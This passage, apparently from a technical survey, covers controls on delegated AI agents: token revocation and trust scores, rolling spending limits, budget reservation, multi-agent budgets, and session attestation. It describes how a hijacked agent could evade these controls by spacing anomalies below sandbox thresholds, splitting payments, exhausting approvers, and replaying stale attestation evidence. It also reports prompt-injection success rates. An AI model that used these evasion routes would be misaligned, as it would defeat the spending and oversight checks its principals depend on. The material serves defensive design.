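### Should a refused call cost the agent its token?

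The gateway stops an out-of-scope call by refusing it. Revoking the token protects against later calls, especially unintended ones that the gateway would allow. Whether to revoke depends on how strongly a refused call suggests that something is wrong with the agent.

The mildest response is to refuse the call and do nothing else. An honest agent can then correct itself, and AgentCap helps by returning the reason for each refusal. But a hijacked agent still has all its permitted tools, and it can keep trying calls until it finds one that the policy's author forgot to restrict.

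Another option is to ask a person for approval instead of refusing outright. *xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) describes a service that does this for some out-of-scope actions. The agent's software submits a proposed action and receives one of three answers: allow, forbid, or seek approval. If approval is needed, the service notifies an approver through a channel such as Slack or text message, and notifies more people if the approver does not respond in time. The approver reviews the action and confirms the decision with a passkey, a login credential stored on a device. If the action is approved, the agent has about 15 minutes to retry it, without gaining any broader permissions.

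Escalation suits rare and consequential actions, where a person can judge whether the principal would want an exception. Its speed depends on the approver, so MacGuire considers it unsuitable for systems that need an immediate response. He reports neither a user study nor timings for successful approvals, so the quality of the decisions is unknown. If 1,000 sessions a day each produce one request that takes two minutes to review, the approvers have about 33 hours of work per day and may start approving requests without reading them. A pending request doesn't suspend the agent's other permissions unless the operator adds a rule for that.

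The harshest option is to revoke the token after a set number of out-of-scope calls. Its cost depends on how often honest agents make mistakes. Suppose an honest agent makes 200 calls in a session and each has a 0.5% chance of being a mistaken out-of-scope call. Assume also that the mistakes are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of a session without any mistakes is:

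0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.367

A one-strike rule therefore ends about 63% of honest sessions. The chance of exactly one mistake is about 0.369 and of exactly two about 0.184. A three-strike rule ends the sessions that remain:

1 − 0.367 − 0.369 − 0.184 ≈ 0.080

That is about 8% of honest sessions. A two-strike rule would end about 26%.

Even 8% is a lot if hijacking is rare. Suppose an attacker hijacks one session in 1,000 and always makes at least three out-of-scope calls. For each hijacked session it stops, the three-strike rule also ends about 80 honest ones. An operator might accept this for an agent that moves money, especially if the principal can re-authorise it quickly. For an agent that sorts documents, the rule would probably cause more trouble than it prevents.

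Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. An agent that misunderstands a tool may repeat the same bad call several times. If mistakes always came in runs of three, with the same average of one mistaken call per session, about 28% of honest sessions would contain at least one run, and the one-strike and three-strike rules would both end those sessions. Counting repeated attempts at the same call as one strike would avoid much of this problem.

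AgentCap decides when to revoke permissions using a trust score, which starts at 0.8 for each agent. A refused call, or an executed call that the host system labels anomalous, multiplies the score by 0.7. Each normal call closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1, so the effect of past bad calls fades. Three such bad calls in a row lower a new agent's score to 0.560, 0.392 and then 0.274. With the default settings, the agent loses write permissions after the second bad call, and AgentCap revokes all its permissions and sandboxes it after the third.

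The score stays much higher when anomalies are spread out. If 50 normal calls come before each of the three anomalies, the score after the third is still about 0.50, well above the sandbox threshold of 0.3. This keeps an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes out of the sandbox, but it does the same for a patient attacker, who could make one attempt after every 50 normal calls without the score ever falling below about 0.48.

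The same rule is much stricter for payments. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8, so a single refusal lowers a new agent's score to 0.56 and blocks its payments until it has made 79 normal calls. Suresh and Gao varied the settings in 23 ways and found that it took between one and ten anomalies for an agent to be sandboxed. Each trial included one legitimate request, which always went through, but this is little evidence of how often an honest agent would be sandboxed over a session of 200 calls.

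The content of a refused call is often better evidence than the number of refusals. If an agent summarising reports asks for a payment tool, this is unlikely to be a slip, and suspending the agent's write permissions after one attempt seems reasonable. If the agent asks for a file that somebody has renamed, the gateway should refuse the call and let the agent continue.

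## Spending limits: cumulative windows and re-authorisation

Since September 2019, EU law has limited how much a person can spend in small electronic payments before having to prove their identity again. The rule is in Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which sets out when a bank must apply strong customer authentication. This check requires two kinds of proof from the payer, such as a PIN and a registered phone. Article 11 lets the bank skip it for contactless payments in shops, and Article 16 for remote payments such as online purchases.

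| Limit | Contactless (Article 11) | Remote (Article 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single payment | €50 | €30 |
| Total since the last strong authentication | €150 | €100 |
| Number of payments since the last strong authentication | 5 | 5 |

Every payment must stay within the first limit, and the bank can choose which of the other two to apply. The EU's 2022 amendment to the regulation concerned access to account data and left these amounts unchanged.

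The totals restart only when the payer passes the check, not at midnight or at the end of the month, so a thief with a stolen card can't get a fresh allowance by waiting. Read literally, Article 16 lets a payer who has already spent €100 make one more payment of up to €30, because it compares the €100 limit with the total of previous payments only.

An agent that pays bills needs a limit on its total spending, because a $500 cap on each payment would still let it make ten payments of $499. Whoever sets the limit also has to choose the spend window, the period over which payments count towards the limit.

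### Fixed and rolling windows

A fixed window starts and ends at set times. Suppose an agent may spend $100 per calendar day. It spends $100 at 23:59, the total resets at midnight, and it spends another $100 at 00:01. Both payments are within the daily limit, but the agent has spent $200 in two minutes.

A rolling window looks back from the moment of each payment. With a 24-hour window, the gateway allows a payment only if:

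new payment + payments in the previous 24 hours ≤ $100

At 00:01 the $100 from 23:59 still counts, so the gateway refuses the second payment. The agent can't spend again until 23:59 that evening.

The difference is largest over short periods. Over 168 hours, the agent can spend at most $700 under the rolling limit but up to $800 under the fixed one, because 168 hours starting at 23:59 touch eight calendar days. Fixed windows are easier to explain and to match with invoices, and a principal who mainly wants to control monthly costs can probably accept them. To limit what a hijacked agent can take before anyone notices, a principal should use a rolling window.

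Rolling windows need more record-keeping, because the gateway must know the time and amount of each recent payment. To save storage, it can keep hourly totals instead and count all of the oldest hour, which makes the limit slightly stricter than stated.

Neither kind of window replaces a cap on single payments. A $20 cap blocks the payment if an agent enters $90 instead of $9, a mistake that would otherwise use up most of the day's budget.

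### Reserving money before paying

Even with a correctly defined window, agents can overspend if two payment requests arrive at the same moment. Suppose $40 remains and two copies of an agent each request $30. The gateway handles the requests in parallel, and each process reads the $40 balance and approves its payment, so the agents spend $60. If each process then writes back the balance it calculated, the record shows $10 left.

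Wang (2026), in *AESP*, prevents this by reserving the money first. AESP is a protocol for agents that pay with digital assets on a blockchain. The agent doesn't hold the key that signs payments. It sends each request to an isolated program, which acts as the gateway. This program reads the amount and the recipient from the payment itself and doesn't rely on the agent's description. It signs the payment if all of these conditions hold, checked in this order:

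1. The amount is within the cap for one payment.
2. The time is within the agent's operating hours.
3. The recipient is on the approved list.
4. The blockchain is on the approved list.
5. The type of operation is on the approved list.
6. The agent has already made a successful payment under this policy, if the policy requires a person to review the first one.
7. The account will keep a minimum balance.
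8. The payment fits within the daily, weekly and monthly limits.

The program makes the eighth check and reserves the amount in all three windows in a single step, without handling any other request in between. In the example, the first request reserves $30 and leaves $10, which is too little for the second request, so the second fails. If the program reserved the amount in the daily window first and in the weekly window a moment later, two requests could still both pass the weekly check.

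The reservation becomes a debit when the program hands over the signed payment. After that, the program must not release the money even if the payment never appears on the blockchain, because the agent could still submit it later.

In one place, Wang describes the daily, weekly and monthly totals as rolling, but the list of policy fields defines the monthly limit by calendar month, which is looser. The reference policy allows 500 units a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. With a calendar-month limit, an agent that spends 500 units on the first four days of every seven can spend 9,000 in 30 days if the month ends after day 16, with 5,000 falling in the first month and 4,000 in the next. A rolling 30-day limit would stop it at 5,000.

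The limits also apply separately to each digital asset, so a principal who allows $500 a day in each of two dollar-pegged currencies allows $1,000 a day in total. If an agent has several policies, it needs to satisfy only one of them, so a forgotten generous policy can permit spending that a strict one would block.

Wang has published the software with 208 tests but has not yet reported results from the planned evaluation. The protection also depends on how the software is installed, because an agent that can reach the signing functions directly can skip all eight checks.

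### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

Payment services sometimes fail to reply, and a missing reply doesn't show whether the money moved. The gateway then has to decide what to do with the amount it reserved.

Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, an experimental draft submitted to the IETF, sets out a procedure for this. An issuer signs a receipt, a kind of delegated token that states what the agent may do, the total budget and the expiry time. The sample receipt allows $2,500 over 24 hours. Because the receipt never changes, it can't show how much of the budget is left. A shared database keeps that figure:

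remaining = total − consumed − reserved

Each payment then goes through the same steps:

1. **Reserve.** The gateway confirms that the payment is within the receipt's scope. The database checks that the receipt is still valid, that the payment has a new identifier and that the amount fits the remaining budget. It then reserves the amount, all in one transaction.
2. **Execute.** The gateway sends the payment.
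3. **Commit.** The database moves the amount from "reserved" to "consumed" and closes the operation.

If the gateway can't prove that the payment didn't happen, it must commit the operation as "indeterminate", which reduces the remaining budget just as a successful payment does. The table shows what happens to a $100 budget when a $30 payment times out.

| Event | Consumed | Reserved | Remaining |
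|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has not spent anything | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| The gateway reserves $30 | $0 | $30 | $70 |
| The gateway sends the payment and gets no reply | $0 | $30 | $70 |
| The gateway commits the payment as indeterminate | $30 | $0 | $70 |

If the gateway instead returned the $30 to the budget after the timeout, the agent could spend the full $100 elsewhere. The first payment might then go through, bringing the total to $130. Schrock therefore lets the gateway restore the budget only if it can prove that the payment never reached a point where it could have taken effect. The agent must also find out what happened to the original payment before trying again under a new identifier.

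The drawback is that an agent can lose budget without buying anything. A shop whose server never replies could use up the whole $100. The principal would lose the use of that budget but not necessarily any money, which is usually the better error for a spending limit. Schrock also doesn't describe a partial commit, so if a hotel booking reserves $200 and the hotel charges $160, the remaining $40 of budget is lost too.

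Schrock stresses that exhausting a budget does not revoke the grant. The agent still has a valid receipt after spending everything, and if it has $5 left, it can still spend that $5. A principal who wants to end the grant early needs a separate source of revocation information, and the operator has to decide how old that information may be. The reservation step is a good place to check the revocation information because every payment must go through that step.

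The database also rejects a second registration of the same receipt with a larger total, so raising the budget requires a new receipt and a new approval. This is a sensible form of re-authorisation, but issuing consecutive receipts recreates the midnight problem. An agent with two such receipts could spend $2,500 just before the first expires and another $2,500 just after the second begins.

Schrock's own team tested the software against simultaneous overspending, repeated requests and crashes during delegation. Nobody has built an independent version, and the prototype doesn't yet include all the fields the draft requires.

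### One budget, several agents

The limit becomes harder to enforce when an agent passes part of its budget to others. In Prakash's protocol for delegating narrower tokens between agents, each token has a budget, and an agent can't pass on a token with a larger budget than its own token has. This budget is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance. The gateway checks that the budget isn't negative, but it doesn't add up what the agent has spent.

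Suppose a coordinating agent has a token for $5.00 and gives 20 other agents tokens for $0.50 each. Each token is valid because $0.50 is less than $5.00, but together they allow $10.00 of spending. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents. When an agent finishes a task, it can add the cost to the token's record, but by default no one else confirms the figure. This can work if one operator runs all the agents and counts their spending centrally. If the agents belong to different organisations, there may be no one who sees the total.

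Schrock's draft counts any budget an agent passes on as spent. The coordinator's remaining budget falls by $0.50 each time it funds another agent, so the first ten transfers succeed and the eleventh fails. Wang has a similar rule for agents that create sub-agents. Both rules depend on a shared record. If two databases each hold a copy of the same receipt, each can approve spending up to the full budget, and comparing their records afterwards won't undo the payments. Schrock allows operators without a shared database to promise a limit for each gateway, but not an overall limit.

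A shared database is hard to maintain when agents work in several regions or companies and their connections sometimes fail. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that no protocol can fully avoid this problem. Suppose two gateways lose contact while one dollar of the budget is still unassigned. If each must be able to spend the dollar without asking the other, both may spend it. They can keep working safely only if the budget was divided between them beforehand.

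Dividing the budget is still not enough. In Zhu and Wang's example, a coordinator may make two paid calls and gives one each to agents A and B:

1. B makes its call.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back A's allowance and gives it to B.
4. B makes a second call.
5. A's payment goes through late.

The agents have now made three paid calls on a budget of two, although every division of the budget added up correctly. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang put every unit of budget in one of six states:

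available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

A unit is in transit while it moves from one database to another, and neither side can spend it. A unit goes into quarantine before the gateway sends the payment and stays there while the outcome is unknown. In the example, A's allowance would remain in quarantine after the timeout, so the coordinator couldn't give it to B.

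Only signed evidence can release a quarantined unit. If the evidence is a receipt for a completed payment, the gateway commits the actual cost and returns the rest, which would save the $40 in the hotel example. The payment service can instead certify that it never accepted the request and has permanently blocked it. Without the block, the delayed request could arrive after the gateway had returned the money to the budget. If no evidence ever arrives, an administrator can write the unit off as forfeited, after which nobody can use it.

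Zhu and Wang tested the rules in a small model and in running software. The model had two units of budget and two actors, and a program that explored all 16,592 reachable states found no overspending. When they changed the rules to allow a refund after a timeout, the program found a violation within a few steps. They then ran ten scenarios on real databases and killed a process nine times at awkward moments, such as after a payment but before the database had recorded it. The software stayed within budget in all ten scenarios.

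These results are good evidence for the rule against refunds after a timeout. They provide less evidence about dividing a budget across organisations, because the running software didn't move any budget between separate databases. Zhu and Wang also didn't test the software with a real payment service, and their guarantee holds only if the service can report on old requests and block late ones. They haven't released the test code, and both work for Accentrust, a company that develops technology for governing agents.

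The method leaves some money idle even when it works as intended. If a coordinator divides $100 equally among five agents, an agent that needs $30 is refused even though the other four hold $80. The coordinator could instead give each agent $10 and hold back $50, which helps as long as the agents can reach the coordinator. A faulty or hijacked agent can also lock up its own share by starting payments that never finish. Zhu and Wang recommend capping how much any one agent can reserve.

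### What to do at the limit

When an agent reaches its limit, the gateway can suspend its payments until the window allows more spending, ask the principal for re-authorisation, or have the issuer revoke the token. Wang, Schrock and the EU regulation differ on which to use, and the right choice depends mainly on how long the task lasts and how much money is involved.

When an agent reaches a rolling spending limit, it can wait until the window allows more spending, which takes up nobody's time. This suits small, regular costs such as paid data lookups, where a delay of a few hours does little harm. But a rolling limit restricts only the rate of loss, so a hijacked agent limited to $100 a day can take $1,400 in two weeks if nobody checks the account.

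Revoking the token caps the total loss at $100. This suits a single errand such as buying a present, because an agent that has spent the whole budget has either finished or gone wrong. It is more disruptive for a longer task. If an agent pays for flights and loses its token before it books the hotel, the principal has to finish booking the trip.

Asking the principal again lets the task continue while still limiting what the agent can spend without approval. The EU rule and AESP both work this way. AESP sends the principal a request whenever a payment fails one of the eight checks, and the principal can approve, reject or change the payment. If the principal doesn't respond before the request expires, which is after 30 minutes by default, the payment counts as refused.

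Each approval should apply to one exact payment. Schrock requires this where an operator asks for human approval of individual payments, so that an agent can't get approval for one recipient and then pay another. AESP lets the principal approve a payment with an ordinary confirmation but requires a fingerprint or face scan to raise the budget. Someone who approves too quickly therefore allows one payment without raising the agent's budget.

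Approval becomes less useful if the principal stops reading the requests. Wang gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes. AESP doesn't yet limit the number of requests, so a hijacked agent that has run out of budget can keep requesting approval.

A lower limit reduces the possible loss but produces more requests. Suppose an honest agent spends $300 a day. If it has to ask after every $100, the principal answers three requests a day. If it has to ask after every $20, there are 15. Now suppose an attacker takes over the agent, spends up to the limit L before each request, and continues until the principal notices. If the principal has a chance p of noticing at each request, the expected loss is:

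expected loss = L / p

With a $100 limit and a 90% chance that the principal notices, the expected loss is about $111. With a $20 limit and a 50% chance, because the principal has become careless, it is $40. The lower limit would lead to a larger expected loss only if the chance fell below 18%. These probabilities are invented, and the formula assumes that each answer is independent, but a person who has approved one request without reading it may well do the same with the next. Even so, fatigue would have to be severe to cancel out the benefit of a lower limit.

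The time spent reading re-authorisation requests is a stronger argument for a higher limit. If attackers hijack the agent once a year, the lower limit saves about $71 a year but requires the principal to read 12 more requests a day, or 4,380 a year, which few people would accept. If a company's agent spends $300,000 a day and the limits are 1,000 times higher, the lower limit saves about $71,000 a year for the same number of requests, which could justify paying someone to read them.

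The request should also list all the payments since the last approval. The payment that crosses the limit may be harmless, and a principal who sees only that one is unlikely to notice the others.

These responses can be combined. An agent might have a rolling limit of $20 a day, need a new approval after every $200, and lose its token at the end of the month. The principal would then get an approval request at most about once every ten days, and a hijacked agent could take no more than $200 without a new approval.

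### Limits and revocation in current payment schemes

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, records the principal's instructions in signed files called mandates. A user who is present at checkout signs the final basket. If the agent will buy something on its own, the user signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time.

A mandate is useful evidence of what the user agreed to. But a signed price limit, like Schrock's receipt without the database, doesn't show what the agent has already spent. To enforce a total across several shops, someone has to keep a shared record of payments. If the user withdraws the mandate before it expires, whoever approves the next payment also has to be told.

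On card networks, the bank that issued the card already approves each payment. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce give the agent a token in place of the card number. Phone wallets use similar tokens, and the bank can suspend or delete one without cancelling the card.

*SoK*, a survey of agent payments (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), describes Agent Pay as processing each payment as a separate authorisation, and therefore as poorly suited to frequent small payments. Separate authorisation also makes revocation quick. If the bank has to approve every payment, it can refuse the next one as soon as it has deleted the token, and it can keep a running total across all shops. Whether the principal gets a rolling limit, a monthly one or none depends on what the bank and the agent's provider offer.

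On a blockchain, an account owner can grant an agent an allowance, which lets it transfer assets up to a set amount that the blockchain itself enforces. Zhang and colleagues also describe programmable wallets that can enforce cumulative limits before approving a payment. Withdrawing an allowance usually takes another transaction, and the agent may still be able to spend until the blockchain confirms that transaction.

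After the principal freezes an agent in AESP, the isolated program signs nothing more for it, but any allowance the agent already has on the blockchain stays valid. The principal has to cancel that allowance separately.

### Many small payments

Staying within a spending limit doesn't show that the agent spent the money on what the principal wanted. Zhang and colleagues point out that a series of valid payments can break the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing. Their criticism applies most strongly to limits on single payments. They list cumulative limits among existing policies, and such a limit would stop the ten payments of $499 but not unwanted purchases within the total.

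Suppose the principal wants to approve any purchase above $50, and the agent has a rolling limit of $100 a day. The agent can buy a $90 item in two payments of $45 without asking. The gateway could catch this by adding up payments to the same recipient, but an attacker with two accounts could avoid that check.

Several agents can split a purchase in the same way. If a principal gives five agents $100 a day each, the combined limit is $500 a day, and cooperating agents can split a purchase of up to that amount while each stays within its own limit. A single budget shared by all five would cap the total, but it would not prevent them from spending it badly.

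Wang's planned evaluation includes about 50 requests of this kind among 1,000 attacks. One example is a quick series of valid payments that uses up the daily allowance within minutes. Wang expects these cases to account for much of the human review. But the published algorithm approves every payment that passes the eight checks, and none of them detects suspicious patterns within the budget. Wang acknowledges that an attacker could spend the whole remaining daily budget within seconds of the start of the agent's operating hours.

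A second, shorter window would slow such an attack down. With rolling limits of $100 a day and $20 an hour, an attacker needs at least four hours to take the full $100, which gives the principal or a monitoring system time to react. A limit on the number of payments, like the five in the EU rule, similarly slows an attack made up of many very small payments. Both limits block some honest purchases. An agent buying a $60 train ticket would exceed the hourly limit and have to ask the principal.

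## Enclave integrity failure: when attestation worsens during a session

Scope checks and spending limits apply to the calls an agent makes, while the third trigger concerns the machine it runs on. A company that lets an agent process its payroll on a rented server may want proof that the server is running the approved software and that the hosting firm can't read the server's memory. Attestation can supply that proof before the agent gets its token, but the proof may no longer be valid an hour later, while the agent is still working. This event has no standard name; "attestation downgrade" is a working term for it.

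### From measurement to token

The IETF sets out the roles in attestation in RFC 9334. The party that produces evidence about a machine is separate from the party that judges it, because a compromised machine could simply declare itself healthy. For the payroll agent, the process runs as follows:

1. **Measurement.** The server computes a hash of each piece of software and stores the hashes in protected hardware.
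2. **Challenge.** The verifier, a separate service that judges evidence, sends the server a random number called a nonce.
3. **Evidence.** The hardware signs the measurements and the nonce with an attestation key, which should never leave the hardware.
4. **Appraisal.** The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, confirms that the key belongs to genuine hardware, and compares the measurements with reference values for the approved software.
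5. **Result.** The verifier signs a rating, usually with an expiry time.
6. **Token.** The issuer reads the rating and, if it is good enough, gives the agent a delegated token.

Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, ran most of this process on a record of an agent's tool call. His verifier was Project Veraison, an open-source model for other verifiers, which uses four ratings from an IETF draft: none, affirming, warning and contraindicated. Veraison rated the expected measurements affirming. When he changed the recorded outcome of the tool call, one measurement changed with it and the rating fell to contraindicated. Altering a single byte of the signed evidence also lowered the rating to contraindicated. He used an emulated security chip, so the experiment tests the verifier's decisions but not the protection that real hardware gives.

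### What a measurement covers

The processor takes a launch measurement before the protected software starts. This value stays the same for the whole session, whatever happens afterwards.

Run-time measurements go into registers that software can extend but not overwrite. Each new measurement changes the register as follows, where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

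If a register starts at zero and the server loads component m₁ and then m₂, the register ends at H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂). Loading them in the opposite order gives a different value. A malicious component can't remove its own measurement, because in practice nobody can find a further measurement that returns the register to an earlier value.

Omega, a system for running agents in the cloud, uses both kinds. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes how it is built on confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware protects from the cloud operator. The processor measures a small monitor program at launch. The monitor then measures the firmware and the next layer of software as they load, and stops the start-up if either differs from its reference value. Omega measures the language model and the agent's code later, when a user first requests them.

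If an attacker exploits a flaw in a running program and alters it in memory, the launch value stays the same, and the registers change only if other software detects the alteration and records it. Bodea and colleagues say that they don't defend against this. They assume that a component keeps behaving as measured once Omega has validated it.

Measurements are also of little use in predicting how a model will behave. A hash of the model file shows which model the server loaded, but not whether that model will obey instructions hidden in an invoice. The Delegation Receipt Protocol ties a user's consent to a particular model, which doesn't settle that question either. Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of prompt-based attack on an agent, and each succeeded in at least 90% of attempts when no rules limited the agent's tool calls. These attacks change what the model reads, not its code or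 weights, so the agent could have passed attestation throughout. Tool rules stopped all the attacks, but the researchers had written a rule for each kind, and one of those rules was a prompt for the user to confirm the action.

A good attestation result therefore can't replace a scope check, though it does mean that the check and the agent's secrets are harder to tamper with.

### How an accepted session gets worse

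A session can lose its good standing in four ways, and in some of them the machine itself hasn't changed at all.

| Cause | Has the machine changed? | How the verifier finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Changed measurement | Yes | It requests fresh evidence |
| Expired evidence | Not necessarily | It checks the time |
| Security advisory that lowers the platform's rating | No | It downloads new rating data from the manufacturer |
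| Revoked hardware key | Not necessarily | It downloads the manufacturer's revocation list |

The last two can be detected without the server's cooperation. A verifier that has kept the original evidence can appraise it again with the new data and reach a different result within moments. A changed measurement appears only in fresh evidence, so detecting the change depends on how often the verifier requests it.

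The gradations can be fine. Intel, for example, publishes a rating for each combination of security-relevant firmware and software versions on its processors, and the verifier looks up the combination that appears in the evidence.

| Intel status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the current security updates |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The updates are current, but the software in the enclave may need extra protection against a known problem |
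| ConfigurationNeeded | The updates are current, but the platform's settings may need to change |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above apply |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks security updates |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks updates and its settings may need to change |
| Revoked | Intel no longer regards this combination as trustworthy |

Intel supplies the status, but the organisation relying on it decides what to accept. A bank might accept only UpToDate for payments, while a travel agency might accept OutOfDate for a week to give its hosting company time to install a patch.

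An advisory also affects many agents at once. If a company runs 200 agents on the same type of server and Intel publishes a flaw, all 200 may go from UpToDate to OutOfDate together. A rule that automatically revokes their tokens would then stop all the company's agents, even though none of them has done anything wrong. The change may also take time to detect. If the verifier downloads rating data once a week, the detection part of the exposure window can last seven days, however often the servers send fresh evidence.

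### Limiting a token to the life of its attestation

The simplest precaution is to make sure that no token lasts longer than the evidence behind it. Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, makes this a requirement. The issuer can apply it to a default token with a simple formula:

token lifetime = min(default lifetime, time left on the attestation)

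Suppose the attestation is valid from 12:00 to 13:00 and the issuer's tokens normally last 30 minutes. A token issued at 12:10 lasts the full 30 minutes, but one issued at 12:50 lasts only 10 because the attestation ends at 13:00.

The issuer may shorten a default lifetime in this way, but it must reject an explicit request for a longer one. If the agent's software requests a 30-minute token at 12:50, it gets no token. This avoids giving the software a token that will fail partway through a job.

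The limit also applies to other agents, because in SPT-Txn, as in Niyikiza's format, a token can't outlast the one it was derived from. Every token in the chain therefore expires by 13:00. The issuer must also reject any attestation without an expiry time, since a token could otherwise depend on a check made months ago.

SPT-Txn doesn't require an enclave. For Coetzee, attestation can also be a signed identity from a cloud provider or from Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. Such an identity shows which program is asking for a token, but not that hardware protects the program's memory. A principal who needs that protection has to require it in the issuer's policy.

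The formula uses only the expiry time known when the token is issued. If an advisory lowers the server's rating at 12:52, a token issued at 12:50 remains valid for another eight minutes. Coetzee offers two ways to respond sooner. One is the Token Status List, on which the issuer can mark the token as suspended or revoked. The gateway must deny the call if its copy of the list has expired.

The issuer can also demand newer evidence for riskier actions. If payments require an attestation less than five minutes old, an agent asking at 12:50 could still get a token to read invoices, but it would have to attest again to get one to pay them. This way, only the most important calls need frequent checks. Coetzee has published a reference implementation and revised the draft after a security review, but reports no measurements of how well these rules work in use.

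*A Core Acceptance Profile for Session-Bound Agent Identity* (Okutomi, 2026), another individual draft, applies the same idea to more expiry times. The party accepting the agent must stop at the earliest of eight limits, including the expiry of the attestation result and the lifetime of the manufacturer's data on the platform. If the token lasts 60 minutes, the attestation result 45 and the manufacturer's data 20, acceptance ends after 20 minutes unless another limit comes first. This prevents the accepting party from relying on a platform rating that the manufacturer may have replaced.

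Okutomi also forbids a silent fallback. If the policy requires attestation and the evidence is missing, the connection must fail. Otherwise, an attacker whose tampered server could not produce good evidence might still get a connection by sending no evidence at all.

### Checking each run

Expiry limits how long delegated authority can last, but detecting a changed enclave measurement before authority expires requires checking again. Omega and the Agent Trust Infrastructure recheck measurements in different ways.

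Omega's user attests the platform once, by sending a nonce and receiving a signed report that covers the virtual machine and the graphics processor that runs the model. The report also covers a public key, which the user and Omega use to set up an encrypted channel. All later requests go through this channel without another platform check.

Omega then produces a separate report for each run of an agent. When the agent has finished, Omega measures the user's input, the user's policy and the result. It adds these measurements to the stored ones for the model, its data and the agent's policy, and signs the full set. The user can check which components produced the answer.

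The report comes after the run, so it can't stop a payment the agent made during that run, although it can justify refusing the next one. A user who attested the platform in the morning also won't learn from the reports if an advisory lowers the processor's rating that afternoon.

A user could repeat the platform check, which Bodea and colleagues measured at 8.3 seconds. They measured 15.6 seconds to attest the model, 1.6 seconds for the agent and about 0.2 seconds for the input and output. Suppose the agent makes 20 calls a minute and the gateway holds them all during each platform check. The table shows the most calls a tampered platform could make before the next check begins and the share of time lost to waiting.

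| Interval between checks | Most calls before the next check | Time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,200 | 0.2% |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 2.8% |
| 1 minute | 20 | 14% |

Five minutes looks like a reasonable compromise for an agent with access to sensitive data. The researchers note that storing the reports would avoid most of the delay. A stored report is enough for a new user who wants proof about components already measured, but it can't show what has changed since.

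The Omega team used an automated proof tool to show that if a user accepts a run's report, a genuine Omega system produced the result. The proof assumes that attestation of the processor and graphics processor works correctly. The tested prototype lacked the measured start-up sequence and the hardware barrier between agents and the rest of the system, so part of the protection exists only as a design.

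In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) check the agent's configuration before it runs. A program outside the model compares three things with an approved record: the name of the running model, the code of a web-search tool and a hash of the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. If any of them differs, the agent doesn't start.

They tested this in a simulation of cooperating organisations, with five language models and usually 75 trials per attack.

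| Attack | Stopped without ATI's attestation check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone tampers with a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The first row is the strongest argument for attestation because the substitute model did the job, so there was no odd behaviour to notice. In the other two rows, the models themselves sometimes refused to follow harmful instructions, though how often varied by model.

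ATI as a whole raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, but that figure includes the effect of its checks on identity, certificates and tool calls, and Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the results instead of measuring them. Prompt injection succeeded about as often at the end as at the beginning, with 52% of attempts stopped, which is consistent with the point that attestation measurements don't show how a model will treat what it reads. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with ATI as without it.

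All the checks for one request took about 174 microseconds. This isn't comparable with Omega's 8.3 seconds, because the simulation involved no hardware evidence. The program read the configuration from the same process as the agent, so an attacker who controlled the host could report the approved model while running another. The simulation checked each request only once, when it entered the system, and wouldn't check again if somebody later edited the prompt or the request moved to a second agent. Nguyen and Husain have since released a software package in which each request from another organisation can carry a signed report of the caller's current configuration. Their results don't come from that package, and its reports still depend on a trustworthy host.

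A gateway could combine the two approaches by comparing the configuration on every request, which adds almost no overhead, and requiring hardware evidence every few minutes to confirm that the host reporting the configuration is sound.

### Veraison: old evidence that still passed

Re-checking attestation helps only if the evidence is new. In August 2026, Sokolov reported that one of Project Veraison's reference schemes accepted old evidence and that a second scheme appeared to have the same gap.

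Veraison sends a new nonce for every check, and an honest server includes it in the evidence it signs. The scheme Sokolov tested verified the signature and the measurements but never compared the nonce in the evidence with the one Veraison had sent. The final result still showed the nonce for the current check, so the nonces appeared to have been compared.

This could defeat re-checking during a session. Suppose a gateway asks for evidence every five minutes:

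1. At minute 0 the server is sound. It sends good evidence, and an attacker keeps a copy.
2. At minute 7 the attacker tampers with the server.
3. At minute 10 the verifier sends a new nonce. The attacker answers with the evidence from minute 0.
4. The signature is genuine and the measurements are right, so the verifier returns an affirming rating.

The attacker can repeat the last two steps at every later check, so tampering can go unnoticed until somebody changes the reference values or withdraws the key. The operator believes the limit is five minutes. The token limits described above don't help either, because the issuer keeps renewing the agent's token based on each affirming rating.

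Both schemes with the gap handle evidence from Trusted Platform Modules, a type of security chip. Sokolov tested one of them and found the gap in the other by reading its code. Three Veraison schemes for other hardware compare the nonces, including the one for AMD's confidential virtual machines, so the problem is a missing step in particular schemes, not a flaw in attestation itself. The emulated chip matters less here, since the scheme would skip the nonce comparison for a real chip too.

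His repair adds one line of code that makes the nonce in the evidence available to the verifier's policy, and a short policy that compares it with the expected nonce. With both, the verifier rated the same evidence affirming in its own session and contraindicated when he submitted it in a later one. He told the maintainers on 28 June 2026. A contributor proposed a change on 10 July, and a maintainer approved it. The change makes the nonce available and adds tests for replayed evidence, but it leaves out the policy, so an operator who installs only that change may still have to add the comparison.

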